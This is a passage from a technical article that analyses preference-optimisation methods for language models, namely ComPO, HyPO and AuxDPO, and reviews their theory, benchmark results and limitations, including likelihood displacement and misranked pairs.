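Their experiments also used open-ended answers scored by a reward model. They didn't test refusals or mathematics, where there are fewer good alternatives to the preferred response. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, a supervised term kept the models from becoming less safe, so protecting the preferred response helped there, though it wasn't the best remedy. For ordinary chat data, a floor on the preferred response's probability, such as DPO-Positive's, or an f just below 1 fits the evidence better than a loss that keeps pushing that probability up.

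## Comparison-based optimisation

All the methods described so far follow the gradient of a loss. Comparison-based preference optimisation (ComPO) trains on some preference pairs without a loss. It makes small random changes to the model's weights and checks whether each change made the preferred response more likely and the dispreferred one less likely. It then moves the weights in a direction estimated from the successful changes. Peter Chen, Xi Chen, Wotao Yin and Tianyi Lin presented the method at the 2025 NeurIPS conference and extended it in September 2026 in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*.

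Chen, Chen and colleagues designed ComPO for pairs whose two responses look similar to the model. Many researchers blame such pairs for likelihood displacement, and Razin and colleagues had filtered them out. Chen, Chen and colleagues object that a pair unsuited to DPO's loss can still contain useful information about which response is better. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) makes the same objection to filtering but proposes a simpler remedy, MixDPO, which uses the difficult pairs for supervised fine-tuning. In the paper's tests with Llama-3-8B and UltraFeedback, MixDPO did better than DPO with an added supervised term.

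### Learning from yes-or-no answers

ComPO is a zeroth-order optimisation method, which means it optimises a function without computing its gradient. Most such methods measure the function's value at nearby points. ComPO uses only a comparison oracle, a procedure that takes two settings of the model's weights and returns whether the second is better, but not by how much.

One-bit gradient estimation finds a direction of improvement from many comparisons, each showing only whether a small random nudge improves the function. If it does, the nudge probably points partly in that direction, and if it doesn't, the opposite nudge probably does. Adding the successful nudges and subtracting the failed ones therefore estimates the direction.

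Suppose a model has two weights, and the best direction is (3, 1). The nudges (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, −0.8) all help, while (−0.6, −0.8) hurts. Adding the first three and subtracting the fourth gives (2.2, 1.0), which is about 6 degrees from the best direction. Four yes-or-no answers are enough because there are only two weights. With millions of weights, a plain sum needs far more nudges to be this accurate, unless the gradient is concentrated in a few weights.

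### The basic and the practical algorithm

ComPO's comparison oracle returns "better" only if a change to the weights raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the dispreferred one. For a batch of pairs, it uses the average change in each log-probability. A change that raises both or lowers both does not count as better, even if it widens the margin between them.

The basic algorithm nudges all the model's weights in m random directions, each by a small distance r. It records yᵢ = −1 if nudge zᵢ passes the test and yᵢ = +1 if it fails. It then looks for the vector g that maximises

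Σ yᵢ ⟨zᵢ, g⟩, subject to ‖g‖₁ ≤ √s and ‖g‖ ≤ 1

Here ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g's entries. Limiting this sum favours sparse vectors, in which a few entries are large and the rest are close to zero. A smaller s strengthens this effect. The algorithm then takes a step of fixed length in the direction −g.

This is impractical for a model with billions of weights, so the version Chen, Chen and colleagues tested takes shortcuts. It nudges only the output layer, the weights that turn the last hidden embedding into a score for each token, and replaces the constrained search with a simple sum.

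Before training, a developer computes both responses' log-probabilities under the reference model. Pairs in which they differ by at most 3 go into a "noisy" set, and the rest into a "clean" set. "Noisy" here means only that the margin is small, not that the label is wrong. The developer runs DPO on the clean pairs and then applies ComPO to the noisy ones:

1. Take a noisy pair, or a small batch of them.
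2. Nudge the output layer in m random directions and test each nudge.
3. Add the nudges that passed, subtract those that failed, and scale the result to length 1.
4. Set every entry below a threshold to zero.
5. Compute p, the share of nudges that passed. If p is above 0.2, move the output layer by γp times the remaining vector, where γ is a step size. Otherwise, leave the model unchanged.

The last rule, the gate, skips pairs for which few nudges succeed. For Mistral-7B, the researchers used 1,600 nudges per step, each of length 0.0005. In the main experiments, ComPO took 100 steps on the first 100 noisy pairs.

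Selecting pairs by margin takes little compute but is crude. Two unrelated answers can have almost the same total log-probability, while two answers with similar content can differ by much more than 3 if one is longer. Chen, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the CHES score may separate pairs more accurately.

### The convergence theorem and its premise

The theorem for the basic algorithm assumes a hidden function f that measures how badly aligned the model is. It has three main conditions:

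- The function is bounded below, and its gradient changes at a limited rate ℓ as the weights move.
- Its gradient is approximately sparse, in the sense that ‖∇f‖₁ ≤ √s ‖∇f‖.
- For any two settings of the weights, the comparison oracle returns "better" exactly when f is lower at the second.

Let Δ be an upper bound on how far f can fall from its starting value. Then, with probability at least 1 − Λ, the algorithm reaches a point where the norm of f's gradient is below ε within about 10ℓΔ/ε² steps. Each step needs a number of nudges proportional to

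s log(2d/s) + log(2T/Λ)

where d is the number of weights and T the number of steps. The number of weights enters only through a logarithm, so a billion weights need not require a billion nudges.

In the proof, the comparison gives the correct answer for every nudge that isn't nearly perpendicular to the gradient. With enough correct answers, the estimate is within 0.5 of the true unit gradient, or about 29 degrees, and each step then lowers f as long as the gradient is not too small.

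The third condition, however, is impossible to meet for almost any language model. The paper doesn't discuss this problem, but three policies are enough to demonstrate it. Measure their log-probabilities for one pair as changes from a common starting point, with the preferred response first:

- A is at (0, 0).
- B is at (1, 1).
- C is at (0.5, −0.5).

Moving from A to C raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the dispreferred one, so C passes the test against A, and f(C) must be lower than f(A). Moving from A to B raises both probabilities, and moving back lowers both. Neither move passes the test, so neither policy can have a lower f than the other, and f(A) = f(B). The same is true of B and C, so f(B) = f(C). Therefore f(A) = f(C), which contradicts f(C) < f(A).

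No function can satisfy these requirements. The three policies can be arbitrarily close together, so the problem arises for any model that can change the two log-probabilities even slightly independently of each other. The theorem is mathematically valid, but it doesn't apply to ComPO's own test.

The condition would be met if the test accepted any nudge that widened the margin, because f could then be the margin with its sign reversed. But this test would accept such nudges even when they made both responses less likely, which ComPO was designed to avoid.

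Research on unreliable comparisons doesn't solve the problem either. *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles* (2026) describes a model in which each comparison is correct with at least a fixed probability, so the majority answer over many repeats is nearly exact. In *Noisy Pairwise-Comparison Random Search for Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2026), comparisons become less informative as two points approach a tie, and the oracle also returns a confidence score. In *Preference-based optimization from noisy pairwise comparisons*, Wang, Wang and Johansson (2025) proved that an algorithm using random nudges and noisy comparisons converges, and tested it on a standard control problem. All three assume an underlying function that the comparisons measure imperfectly. The inconsistency in ComPO's comparisons isn't random, so repeating its comparison of A and B would give the same answer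 every time.

### Where the average step points

Although the theorem doesn't apply, we can still calculate what ComPO does to a single pair. The following calculation isn't from the paper. It assumes the nudges are small enough that log-probabilities change in proportion to them, and it leaves out the thresholding.

A nudge z passes if ⟨z, g⁺⟩ is positive and ⟨z, g⁻⟩ is negative, where g⁺ and g⁻ are the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. Only the part of the nudge that lies in the plane of these two gradients matters. In that plane, each condition allows half of all directions, and the two halves overlap in a wedge. The angle of the wedge equals the angle between the gradients, arccos ρ, where ρ is the gradient cosine. Random nudges are equally likely to point in any direction, so

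share of nudges that pass = arccos(ρ) / (2π)

The middle of the wedge gives the average direction of the nudges that pass:

g⁺/‖g⁺‖ − g⁻/‖g⁻‖

Subtracting the failed nudges doesn't change this direction. All nudges together average to zero, so the failed ones point the opposite way on average.

This is an ordinary preference step with incentives of 1/‖g⁺‖ and 1/‖g⁻‖. The incentive ratio is therefore ‖g⁻‖/‖g⁺‖, which is the centre of the disentanglement band and the target of reward calibration. On average, ComPO achieves this ratio without measuring either gradient. For the example pair used earlier, with gradient norms of 1 and 2 and a ρ of 0.8, the preferred response would rise at a rate of 0.2 and the dispreferred response would fall at 0.4.

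But it would never take that step, because of the gate:

| Gradient cosine ρ | Share of nudges that pass | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 33% | Step |
| 0 | 25% | Step |
| 0.31 | 20% | Borderline |
| 0.5 | 17% | Skip |
| 0.8 | 10% | Skip |
| 0.95 | 5% | Skip |

With the gate at 0.2, ComPO skips pairs whose ρ is above about 0.31. These pairs have the most entangled gradients, so they are the most likely to cause displacement. At a ρ of 0.31, an ordinary DPO step on the output layer would lower the preferred response's probability only if the dispreferred response's gradient were at least 3.2 times as long as the preferred response's. ComPO thus avoids displacement partly by filtering, although it was designed to use pairs that other methods filter out.

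Counts published by Chen, Chen and colleagues allow a rough check. For the first ten noisy pairs, the number of nudges that passed, averaged over eight runs, ranged from 242 to 591. If each count is out of the default 1,600 nudges for Mistral-7B, the shares range from 15% (ρ of about 0.58) to 37% (ρ of about −0.68). Three of the ten pairs fall below the gate.

About half of all small nudges would pass a test based on a single smooth function, so these counts also fit the objection to the theorem. The counts vary between runs about as much as random sampling from a fixed share would. They are therefore reproducible, as the researchers point out, but we can learn little from this about whether the resulting steps improve the model.

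The small-margin rule also appears to be poor at finding entangled pairs, since most of these ten have a low gradient cosine. The counts cover only the output layer, but Chen, Wu and colleagues, who introduced the disentanglement band, found that on Mistral-7B the band computed from output-layer gradients was similar to the one computed from the gradients of all the weights.

### How accurate is one step?

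The average direction would emerge clearly only from an enormous number of nudges. By the same kind of calculation, the cosine between the practical estimate and that direction, before thresholding, is about

√( m(1 − ρ) / (πd) )

Mistral-7B's output layer has about 131 million weights. With 1,600 nudges and a ρ of zero, the cosine is about 0.002, so nearly all of the step is random.

Such a step can still help, because a random direction among 131 million weights typically has a cosine of only about 0.0001 with any particular gradient. The useful part of the step is therefore about 20 times larger than the random part when measured along the intended direction. But the estimate is very far from the 29 degrees in the proof. The basic algorithm is accurate because it searches only among sparse vectors, which the practical algorithm does not do.

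The calculation also suggests a baseline: compute both output-layer gradients directly, which is possible because a language model's log-probabilities are differentiable, then divide each by its norm and subtract. This gives the exact direction that ComPO estimates with 1,600 nudges, and doesn't require backpropagation through the rest of the model. Chen, Chen and colleagues don't report such a comparison, so it is unclear whether the random nudges add anything useful.

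### Results after DPO

The main experiments used UltraFeedback and four models. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent. The last two columns are for ComPO applied after DPO on the clean pairs, and the figures after ± are standard deviations.

| Model | DPO on all pairs | DPO on clean pairs | With ComPO, best of five runs | With ComPO, average of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
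| Mistral-7B Base | 9.71 | 9.41 | 11.66 | 11.04 ± 0.39 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 24.14 | 23.89 | 26.17 | 25.02 ± 0.91 |
| Llama-3-8B Base | 4.14 | 4.28 | 5.39 | 4.66 ± 0.53 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32.59 | 32.92 | 35.79 | 34.15 ± 1.04 |

The headline results are the best of five runs. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the best run beat DPO by 2.0 points, but the average run beat it by only 0.9, about one standard deviation. On Mistral-7B Base, the average gain was more than three standard deviations. The DPO figures have no standard deviations, so we don't know how much they vary between runs.

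The DPO baselines could also have been stronger. Meng and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model of the same size with DPO and reached 40.3%, though they used different training pairs. Better data for ordinary DPO might therefore help more than adding ComPO.

Removing the low-margin pairs from DPO made little difference, further evidence that a small margin is a weak sign of a harmful pair. Applying ComPO, with 3,300 nudges per step, to a Mistral-7B-Instruct model trained with DPO on all pairs raised the win rate from 24.14% to 27.03%. Starting from a model trained with DPO on only the clean pairs gave 27.14%, again the best of five runs. Developers could therefore apply ComPO to an existing DPO model without retraining it on a filtered dataset.

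Other benchmarks gave less consistent results. On Arena-Hard, Mistral-7B-Instruct fell from 14.4% with DPO to 10.5% with ComPO, slightly below its 10.9% before any preference training. The average answer length had also dropped from 513 to 468, and Chen, Chen and colleagues suggest that Arena-Hard's raw win rate favours longer answers.

The result seems to depend heavily on the judge. With GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4 Turbo, DPO scored 10.4%, while ComPO averaged 10.8% with the original 1,600 nudges and 11.0% with 3,300. DPO's score dropped by four points between the judges, while ComPO's hardly changed. The original fall may therefore reflect a bias in GPT-4 Turbo towards something in the DPO answers, possibly their length. Still, neither judge's scores showed a large improvement.

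The MT-Bench result for the same model is harder to believe. Its average score rose from 5.86 to 7.69, while none of the other three models gained more than 0.21 over DPO. A hundred small steps on the output layer seem unlikely to cause such a large gain. An undisclosed difference in how the judge graded the answers would be a simpler explanation.

### Results after SimPO

The researchers also applied ComPO to published models trained with SimPO, a method related to DPO that compares average log-probabilities per token and uses no reference model. The table shows scores before and after ComPO.

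| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 40.22 → 42.27 | 41.18 → 43.17 | 20.8 → 22.0 | 7.62 → 7.64 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 48.71 → 49.53 | 43.66 → 45.03 | 36.3 → 37.3 | 7.66 → 7.70 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 60.36 → 62.42 | 55.59 → 57.20 | 61.1 → 61.1 | 8.77 → 8.79 |

These starting models were much stronger than the DPO ones, so the gains are harder to attribute to a weak baseline. No score fell, but most of the changes are small, and the researchers don't report how much scores varied between runs for this comparison.

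A model can have a higher length-controlled win rate without giving shorter answers. In one example from the 2026 paper, the ComPO model's list of programming libraries is visibly longer than the DPO model's because it adds advantages and disadvantages for each library.

### Does ComPO reduce likelihood displacement?

The direct evidence is one preference pair for each of two models. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the preferred response started at a log-probability of −46.761 and the dispreferred one at −47.410. In each of three separate runs with γ set to 1, the preferred response's log-probability rose by 0.008 to 0.033, and the dispreferred one's fell by 0.107 to 0.115. For Gemma-2-9B-it, the changes were about 0.01 or less.

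All these changes were in the intended direction or zero, but they were tiny, and the algorithm selects its steps by testing for exactly these changes. Likelihood curves for held-out pairs would strengthen the evidence, but the paper doesn't provide them. When first publishing the method, the team described the corresponding results for Mistral-7B as mixed and suggested limited model capacity as a possible reason.

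The size of the changes also doesn't fit the simple calculation above, which implies that raising γ from 0.1 to 1 should make each change about ten times as large. In Llama, the dispreferred response's fall grew from at most 0.001 to more than 0.1, while the preferred response's rise didn't double in one run. Curvature, thresholding or chance could explain this, and one pair isn't enough to tell which.

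Even a perfect test on both responses would solve only part of the problem, because it ignores every response outside the pair. In the comparison of No with Never, a nudge that makes No more likely and Never less likely can also make Yes more likely and still pass.

Chen, Chen and colleagues cite Razin and colleagues' finding that DPO can weaken refusals, but they don't measure refusal rates. Their appendices contain one example labelled as harmful, a request for a list of the funniest ways to die. The SimPO model and its ComPO version both write the list, but the ComPO version adds a cautionary introduction. Chen, Chen and colleagues say this doesn't establish that the model is safer.

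ComPO's gate could help in refusal training. The gradients of two similar refusals may well have a high cosine similarity, in which case ComPO would skip the pair instead of lowering the probability of a good refusal. This would be easy to test on the pairs that Razin and colleagues used.

### Which parts of the method matter?

The researchers varied ComPO's settings on Mistral-7B-Instruct, with five runs for most settings. The average length-controlled win rate rose with the number of nudges per step, from 24.72% with 800 to 25.02% with 1,600, 25.91% with 3,300 and 26.49% with 5,400. This is expected of a very noisy estimate, because its cosine with the intended direction grows with the square root of the number of nudges.

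Thresholding had a larger effect. These results are for 3,300 nudges:

| Share of output-layer weights changed in a step | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 23.42 ± 1.03 |
| 63% | 24.01 ± 0.91 |
| 6% | 26.06 ± 0.81 |
| 1% | 25.91 ± 0.95 |
| 0.15% | 23.82 ± 0.23 |

Without thresholding, ComPO did no better than the model it started from, which scored 23.89%. The version that the calculation describes exactly therefore didn't help in practice. Changing only 0.15% of the weights had little effect on the model.

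The threshold may help because the largest entries contain more of the useful signal. But setting entries to zero also shortens the step, since the algorithm doesn't rescale the vector afterwards. A run with shorter steps and no threshold could separate these two effects.

Tripling the number of noisy pairs to 300 raised the win rate only from 25.91% to 26.28%, though the Arena-Hard score with GPT-4.1 rose from 11.0% to 11.8%. Nudging parts of two other layers in addition to the output layer raised the AlpacaEval score from 25.02% to 26.00% with 1,600 nudges. This suggests that nudging only the output layer lowers performance somewhat.

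### Memory and compute

ComPO needs little memory because it doesn't backpropagate through the model or store all the nudges. Its memory use peaked at about 23 GB per GPU for Llama-3-8B, compared with 77 GB for DPO and 69 GB for SimPO. The comparison isn't controlled, since ComPO ran on A40 GPUs and the other two on H100s. Training small adapters can also reduce DPO's memory use.

ComPO needs a lot of computation for each pair. Testing 600 nudges on Mistral-7B took about 50 seconds on 30 A40 GPUs. At that rate, 100 steps with 1,600 nudges each would take about 3.7 hours, or 110 GPU-hours, to learn from 100 pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* reports that training on the full dataset took about 40 minutes on eight H100s. H100s are much faster than A40s, but ComPO would clearly still need a lot of computation to process a large dataset.

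After thresholding, each update step changes only about 1.18% of Mistral-7B's output-layer weights, or roughly 1.5 million. That is about 0.02% of the whole model, not 0.0002% as the team first reported. Different steps can change different weights, so a full run may change more.

### Online ComPO

The original method learns only from a fixed dataset and does not limit how far the model drifts from the reference model. The 2026 extension, online ComPO, adds such a limit. It still takes its direction from the noisy pairs, but it also samples new responses from the current policy to estimate the drift, and nobody has to rate them.

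In the basic version, the algorithm computes the exact KL divergence between the proposed policy and the reference model. If the divergence is above a limit τ, the algorithm rejects the step. A second theorem then bounds how much worse the current policy can be than the best policy within the limit:

gap ≤ C × √err

Here err is the average squared error of the policy's implicit rewards in predicting differences in true reward between responses sampled from the reference model. The constant C limits how much more likely any response can be under an allowed policy than under the reference model, an assumption known as coverage.

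The bound is correct, but it offers little support for ComPO's comparisons. It applies to every policy within the limit, including the one that training starts from. The proof does not use the direction of the steps, and the theorem does not imply that err decreases during training.

The practical version is also different from the one in the theorem. It measures the drift of the current policy, not the proposed one, and divides each response's log-probability ratio by the response's length. The resulting number isn't a KL divergence and can be negative. Instead of rejecting steps, the practical version shortens them:

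step size = γ / (1 + c × max(drift − threshold, 0))

If the damping strength c is 1 and the drift is 0.5 above the threshold, the step is two-thirds of its normal length. Chen, Chen and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't cover this rule.

The algorithm also replays batches. Training runs in blocks of 50 steps, and in each block the algorithm sometimes redraws a batch that passed the gate in the previous block and tests it with new random nudges. The formula for the share of nudges that pass implies that these batches tend to have the lowest gradient cosine. Replay therefore concentrates training even more on pairs whose responses are easy to move in opposite directions.

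The experiments used three smaller models and GPT-4.1 as the judge. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, then the win rate on Arena-Hard.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Gemma-3-4B-it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 12.70 / 16.2 | 11.16 / 9.8 | 34.54 / 54.8 |
| DPO | 15.28 / 29.3 | 11.72 / 11.6 | 38.30 / 56.9 |
| DPO, then offline ComPO | 16.20 / 30.8 | 12.35 / 11.9 | 40.00 / 57.7 |
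| DPO, then ComPO with damping | 17.43 / 31.4 | 12.70 / 12.4 | 42.07 / 63.3 |
| DPO, then ComPO with damping and replay | 18.57 / 32.6 | 13.05 / 12.8 | 42.55 / 63.7 |

Every addition improved every score in the table, which suggests that at least one of them helped. But each score is a single figure without a standard deviation, and many of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs in the Mistral experiments.

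Gemma's result stands out on Arena-Hard, where offline ComPO added 0.8 points to DPO and damping added another 5.6. Damping can only shorten a step, so if γ was the same in both runs, the offline steps were probably too long for this model. A smaller fixed step might then have achieved much of the gain without sampling new responses, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

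## Rankings that stay wrong or are reversed

ComPO and the modified losses try to control how the probability of each response moves. Even when both probabilities move the right way, a model can give the worse response the higher probability. One cause is that the reference model already favours the worse response, and DPO's training signal fades before the policy has corrected the mistake. The other is that the model can't represent the preferences behind the data, so fitting one comparison forces it to get another wrong.

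### When the reference model is already wrong

DPO gives each pair a weight of σ(−β(m − m_ref)), where m is the policy's margin and m_ref is the reference model's. A negative m_ref means the reference model ranks the pair wrongly. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, call such pairs pessimistic. In their example, beta is 1, the reference margin is −3, and training has raised the policy's margin to −1. The policy still makes the dispreferred response 2.7 times as likely as the preferred one. But its margin is 2 higher than the reference model's, so the pair's weight has already dropped from 0.5 to 0.12. They call this premature satisfaction. At the more usual beta of 0.1, the weight drops by the same amount with margins of −30 and −10, which long responses can easily have.

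In 2024, Chen, Malladi and colleagues calculated how far the loss must fall before a ranking becomes correct. The policy's margin must reach zero, where the loss is −log σ(−β m_ref) and m_ref is the reference model's margin. The table gives values for β = 0.1.

| Reference margin | Loss at which the ranking becomes correct | Pair's weight at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| −10 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
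| −30 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| −50 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

In DPO, a pair with a reference margin of −50 has almost no influence on training by the time its ranking is about to change. IPO is designed to raise each pair's margin by a fixed amount, so if the reference margin is further below zero than that amount, the ranking is still wrong when the IPO loss reaches zero.

Because of the KL penalty, even ideal DPO or RLHF training can leave some pairs wrongly ranked. If 70% of raters prefer one response, ideal training at a beta of 0.1 raises the margin by log(0.7/0.3)/0.1, or about 8.5, so a pair with a reference margin of −10 would stay wrongly ranked. Chen and colleagues calculated the share of pairs that ideal training would rank correctly on AlpacaFarm, which has several human ratings per pair. For the four models they examined, the median over a range of betas was between 93% and 99%, but the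 actual models ranked only 40% to 42% of pairs correctly.

### How often trained models misrank pairs

Those low figures partly reflect length. Preferred responses are usually longer, which lowers their log-probability, so a model can score below 50% without favouring bad answers. Averaging the log-probability over tokens raised the same four models to 53% or 54%, still only slightly better than chance.

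Comparing models before and after DPO is more informative. On the test set of Anthropic's helpfulness data, length-normalised accuracy went from 51.8% before DPO to 51.4% after it for Tülu 2, and from 49.5% to 50.9% for Zephyr. Both are 7-billion-parameter models, and Tülu 2 is open. These results are limited evidence about the pairs the models were trained on, so Chen and colleagues also trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2 7B and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs.

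The loss fell steadily, mostly because the models widened the margin on pairs they already ranked correctly. When the loss on held-out data reached its minimum, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the rankings that were wrong at the start. Accuracy improved substantially only long after that point, when the models were overfitting. The pairs hardest to correct tended to be much longer than the easy ones.

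A model that ranks answers more accurately doesn't necessarily write better ones, and Chen and colleagues don't recommend using ranking accuracy to measure quality. Early in training, Pythia-2.8B's ranking accuracy rose along with its win rate, as judged by GPT-4. Once the weights had moved further from the reference model, accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell.

### Setting negative reference margins to zero

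In February 2026, Yuan and colleagues proposed Hybrid-DPO, or HyPO, which shares its short name with an unrelated method from 2024. It changes one term of the DPO loss:

L = −log σ( β[ m − max(0, m_ref) ] )

If the reference model ranks a pair correctly, the loss is the same as in DPO. Otherwise, the loss sets the reference margin to zero, so the weight stays above 0.5 until the policy ranks the pair correctly. In the example with margins of −3 and −1, the weight is 0.73 instead of DPO's 0.12.

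Yuan and colleagues argue against the simpler remedy of dropping the reference model altogether, as SimPO does, because the reference model also stabilises training. When it ranks a pair correctly, it provides a sensible starting point for the policy and helps keep the policy from drifting too far. They also argue that replacing it with a better model isn't enough. About 45% of UltraFeedback pairs had a negative margin even when the reference was a Llama-3-8B model already trained with SimPO.

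To isolate the effect of the change, they trained the same fine-tuned Llama-3-8B model with each method on UltraFeedback. They also tried DPO with a supervised term, using the best of five strengths for that term.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Held-out pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3% | 21.9% | 55.9% |
| DPO with a supervised term | 26.1% | 21.9% | 56.3% |
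| HyPO | 28.8% | 28.5% | 60.4% |

HyPO did best on every measure and took about as long to train as DPO, but it still left about 40% of the pairs wrongly ranked. It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from correcting real mistakes. The comparison used a beta of 0.01, at which DPO's weight fades noticeably only when the reference margin is around −100 or lower. Margins that low probably come mainly from differences in length. If so, HyPO adds the most weight to pairs whose preferred response is much longer. This would fit with the raw win rate rising by 6.6 points and the length-controlled win rate by only 4.5.

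The paper's headline result, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO, comes from a fuller version of HyPO that uses a SimPO-trained model as the reference and subtracts a further 10 from the margin, so the policy must separate the responses by more. This version reached a length-controlled win rate of 34.7% on the same Llama model, compared with 33.2% without the extra margin and 29.3% with the ordinary reference model. The ablations don't include DPO with the SimPO-trained reference, so it is unclear how much of the improvement depends on HyPO's own change.

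SimPO, which has no reference model, scored 30.7% in the same setting after correction for length. This was higher than the simple version of HyPO, although SimPO's raw win rate was lower. The evidence that a reference model helps therefore comes mostly from the fuller version of HyPO, which requires training a SimPO model first.

HyPO has other drawbacks. On GSM8K, the test of school mathematics, the fuller version scored below DPO in three of four settings. With the base Llama model, for example, it scored 49.7% against DPO's 54.7%. Yuan and colleagues also warn that HyPO can amplify labelling errors. If a label is wrong and the reference model therefore ranks the two responses the other way, HyPO pushes harder towards the worse response than DPO would. HyPO also doesn't prevent likelihood displacement, because it changes only the weight of each pair and so leaves the incentive ratio at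 1.

### Rewards the model can't represent

A wrong ranking can also come from the limits of the model being trained. Gopalan and colleagues showed in October 2025 how this follows from what the DPO loss measures. With unlimited data, the average loss on a pair is a constant plus a KL divergence between two probabilities. One is the true probability that a rater prefers the first response to the second, and the other is the probability implied by the policy's implicit rewards. Over the whole dataset, DPO therefore looks for the policy that minimises

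Σ n × KL( true preference ‖ implied preference )

The sum covers every pair of responses, and n is the number of times that pair appears in the data. Geometrically, DPO projects the true reward onto the set of rewards that the model can express. If the true reward is in that set, DPO finds it regardless of how often each pair was compared. Otherwise the model is misspecified, meaning that it can't fit every comparison, and the counts determine which ones it fits best.

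Their example has one prompt and three responses, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The second response is the best and the third is the worst. The policy has a single parameter, θ (theta), and its probabilities are proportional to

e^θ, e^−θ and 1

The reference model has θ = 0 and gives each response a probability of one third. Apart from a shared constant, the policy's implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0. The first and second responses therefore always rank on opposite sides of the third, although both are better than it.

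Suppose almost all the data compares the first response with the third. Their true rewards differ by 1, so raters prefer the first 73% of the time. DPO fits this by setting βθ to 1, so θ is 0.5 when β is 2. The first response correctly becomes more likely relative to the third. But the same parameter also controls the second response, which is the best one, and its probability falls from 0.33 to 0.19. Training therefore lowers the mean reward from 1 to 0.88.

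The outcome depends on which pairs the data contains. The table extends the calculation to other datasets, still with a beta of 2. The last row shows the policy that maximises the RLHF objective using the true rewards.

| Comparisons in the data | θ | Probabilities of the three responses | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Almost all first against third | 0.5 | 0.51, 0.19, 0.31 | 0.88 |
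| Almost all first against second | −0.25 | 0.25, 0.42, 0.33 | 1.09 |
| Almost all second against third | −1 | 0.09, 0.67, 0.24 | 1.42 |
| All three pairs equally often | −0.21 | 0.27, 0.41, 0.33 | 1.08 |
| Best policy under the RLHF objective | −0.33 | 0.23, 0.45, 0.32 | 1.13 |

Comparing the best response with the worst gives the highest mean reward here, but the policy moves three times as far from the reference model as the KL penalty justifies.

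Neither noisy data nor a poor optimiser causes the reversal. The calculation uses the exact preference probabilities of the Bradley-Terry model, and collecting more comparisons in the same proportions would only make the result more certain. When only the first and third responses are compared, θ = 0.5 is the exact minimum of the loss. Gopalan and colleagues also ran the example with 50 comparisons of the first and third responses and five of each other pair. DPO ended at θ = 0.40, the minimum of the loss if beta is 1, with a mean reward of 0.895.

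RLHF can't fail in this way if its reward model is accurate. The reference model is one of the policies available to RLHF, and its KL penalty is zero. The best policy's mean reward minus its KL penalty must therefore be at least the reference model's mean reward, so its mean reward can't be lower than the reference model's.

### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues designed AuxDPO to move DPO towards the RLHF solution. It gives every response in the training data an auxiliary variable, δ (delta), which is added to the response's implicit reward:

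L = −log σ( r̂(y⁺) − r̂(y⁻) + δ(y⁺) − δ(y⁻) )

Without a restriction on δ, these extra numbers could account for all the preferences and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore allows only the part of the reward that wouldn't change which way RLHF moves the policy. For a single prompt, the condition is

Σ π_ref(y) × δ(y) × ∇log π_ref(y) = 0

The set of δ values that satisfy it is called a null space. In the three-response example, the gradients under the reference model are 1, −1 and 0, so the condition requires the first two responses to have the same δ. The true rewards then split into two parts:

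(1, 2, 0) = (−0.5, 0.5, 0) + (1.5, 1.5, 0)

The policy can represent the first part by setting βθ to −0.5, and δ supplies the second. All three comparisons now fit exactly, so how often each one appears no longer matters. In the run with 50 comparisons of the first and third responses, AuxDPO raised the probability of the best response to 0.51 and the mean reward to 1.20. IPO and DPO-Positive both reduced the mean reward to 0.969, a smaller drop than DPO's only because they moved the policy less.

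For a large model, enforcing the condition over the whole dataset would take too much memory. AuxDPO instead adds a penalty for violating it within each batch, along with a small term that stops δ from shrinking to zero.

The main test used Llama-3.1-8B and MMLU-Pro, whose multiple-choice questions cover subjects such as law, chemistry and history. The researchers trained the model either on UltraFeedback or on pairs made from other MMLU-Pro questions. The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly.

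| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 25.37 | 25.37 |
| DPO | 27.06 | 46.60 |
| IPO | 31.73 | 47.17 |
| DPO-Positive | 32.64 | 48.25 |
| AuxDPO | 39.26 | 51.95 |

Training on UltraFeedback with DPO made the model worse in several MMLU-Pro subjects, including history, where its accuracy fell from 38.1% to 32.6%. AuxDPO raised it to 47.4%. However, UltraFeedback consists of general instructions and is unlikely to teach a model much of what MMLU-Pro tests, so much of the gain probably comes from better use of knowledge the model already had, or from giving answers in the expected form.

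AuxDPO also did well when Gopalan and colleagues measured whether models gave the better response a higher probability. Training Qwen3-0.6B on UltraFeedback with DPO lowered its accuracy on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of preference pairs, by 8.2% relative to its starting value, while training with AuxDPO raised it by 18.4%. However, IPO did better than AuxDPO for Llama-3.2-1B on MMLU-Pro.

Training the 8-billion-parameter model with AuxDPO took about 82 GB of memory on most of the eight GPUs, compared with 29 GB for DPO.

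### How far the example carries over

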